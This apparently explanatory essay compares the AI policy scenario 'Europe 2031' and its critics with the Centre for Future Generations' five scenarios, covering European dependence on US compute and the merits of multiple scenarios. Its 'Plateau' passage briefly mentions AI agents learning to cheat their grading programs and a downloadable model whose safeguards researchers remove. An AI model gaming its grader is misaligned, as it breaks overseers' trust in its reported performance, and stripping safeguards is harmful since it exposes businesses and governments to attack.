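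It is unclear whether *Europe 2031* was written backwards from its ending. It describes itself as an attempt to trace its events to trends visible today. But it opens with Caroline shaking in a Washington bathroom in 2031 before going back to 2025, so its readers, at least, start from the disaster. Working backwards is a respectable method. A safety engineer may start with an explosion and ask which valves would have to fail to cause it. This can reveal a route to disaster that nobody had noticed, but to estimate how likely that route is, the engineer also needs to know how often the valves fail.

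Pearl's claim about readers is stronger. Juijn and colleagues label their work "disciplined imagination, not a prediction". Yet Schaefer writes that it had "only forecast" blocked models for 2029, and the Dutch members asked about a "finding", a word people normally use for research. Schaefer, an attentive journalist, also seems to have filled in the ending by reporting that the EU "caves" over ASML. The scenario stops before the leaders decide, and Caroline later says only that Europe "screwed up royally".

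But asking for advice, as Pearl's readers did, isn't proof of confusion. People ask how to prepare for house fires without predicting one.

### Would the data centres help?

Several experts agreed with Europe 2031 that Europe is too dependent but rejected its remedy. Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, told Schaefer that building with American companies would give Europe "a false sense of security". Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, worried about safety and thought Europe 2031 overlooked successes such as Europe's code of practice for large AI models. Giorgos Verdi, of the Open Markets Institute Europe, said it unfairly portrayed officials as ignorant.

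The longest reply is von Thun's *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*. American companies already control 70% of Europe's cloud infrastructure, and von Thun argues that they will obey Washington regardless of European law. Juijn answers that Europe could cut the power to a data centre on its own soil. This would be a serious threat if the data centre also did work that Americans needed, but if it served only European hospitals and banks, the shutdown would hurt Europe.

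Von Thun thinks Europe's market gives it better leverage. He cites an estimate that AI companies limited to American customers would need $2,400 a month from each of 70 million office workers, or about $2 trillion a year. Juijn expects computing power to be so scarce that the companies won't miss European customers. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how scarce computing power will be. Europe can bargain with access to its market if there is plenty, but a shortage would make computing capacity on European soil much more valuable, as it does in the story.

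Schaefer presents the Fable shutdown as reality overtaking the scenario, and von Thun cites it as a reason to build European alternatives. The shutdown supports their shared belief that Washington may cut off access, but it doesn't settle their disagreement, because both sides would have expected such a cutoff.

Von Thun also complains that the story's emotional tone makes readers accept debatable premises, and opens with a rival story to show this. In it, Europe has borrowed heavily to subsidise American data centres, the AI bubble bursts, and President Vance invades Greenland and switches off Europe's cloud services. Like Bloch's answer to the Citrini memo, it uses the same form as the original to reach the opposite conclusion. Von Thun and the experts in Brussels evidently still questioned the premises, but they knew the subject well, and ordinary readers might find that harder.

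### Five futures instead of one

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) took the opposite approach with its five scenarios for policymakers. They differ mainly in whether AI that does AI research brings rapid progress and whether one actor or many control the technology. Each scenario has a list of assumptions and two endings, for a total of ten endings, compared with two in *AI 2027*.

In the "Plateau" scenario, AI progress stalls. Companies run out of good training data, agents learn to cheat the programs that grade them, and investors lose patience. In 2027 the company FrontierAI bets on one last giant training run. In one ending the run disappoints, shares crash, and people get time to adapt to useful but limited tools. In the other it succeeds, and a rival soon releases a similar model that anyone can download. Researchers remove that model's safeguards, and hackers use it to overwhelm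 small businesses and local governments.

An official can use a set like this to test one policy against several futures. Suppose she thinks new data centres would gain her country €100 billion if AI advances quickly but lose €80 billion if it stalls. Protecting hospitals and town halls from hackers would gain €40 billion in the first case and €30 billion in the second. If she gives rapid progress a 60% chance, the data centres are worth €28 billion on average and the protection €36 billion. She should prefer the data centres only if she puts that chance above about 65%. If she had read only *Europe 2031*, she might have compared just the gains under rapid progress and chosen the data centres.

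The lists of assumptions also help readers notice when a scenario has failed. In "Plateau", funding for ever-larger AI projects runs out before the end of 2026, but Juijn and colleagues note that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round that March. An official can discard this version of the plateau and still use four other scenarios, although progress could stall later for some other reason.

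Readers given a set of five scenarios may assume that all are equally likely, or choose the one that would require the least of them. In 2025, a Commission official who disliked the whole subject could have settled on "Plateau" in good conscience. Reading a set also takes more patience. "Plateau" has no character like Caroline, only companies, governments and markets, so it seems unlikely to move readers emotionally.

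The clearest use of CFG's five scenarios so far is in its own follow-up report, *AI Preparedness*, which draws on them to identify twenty policy options for Europe and warns against betting heavily on one outcome. *Europe 2031* reached a national parliament within a week. The contrast suggests that a single story attracts more attention, but the comparison isn't fair, because *Europe 2031* also happened to appear two days before the American government did something very like its plot.
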